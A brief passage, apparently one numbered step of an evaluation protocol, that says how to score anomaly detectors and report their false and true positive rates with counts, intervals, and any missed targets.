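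4. Score new normal inputs and anomalies, with the intended shift. Report the achieved false positive rate and the true positive rate for each model, with the counts behind them and 95 per cent intervals. If the achieved rate misses the target, report the miss and give any result at a corrected threshold separately.
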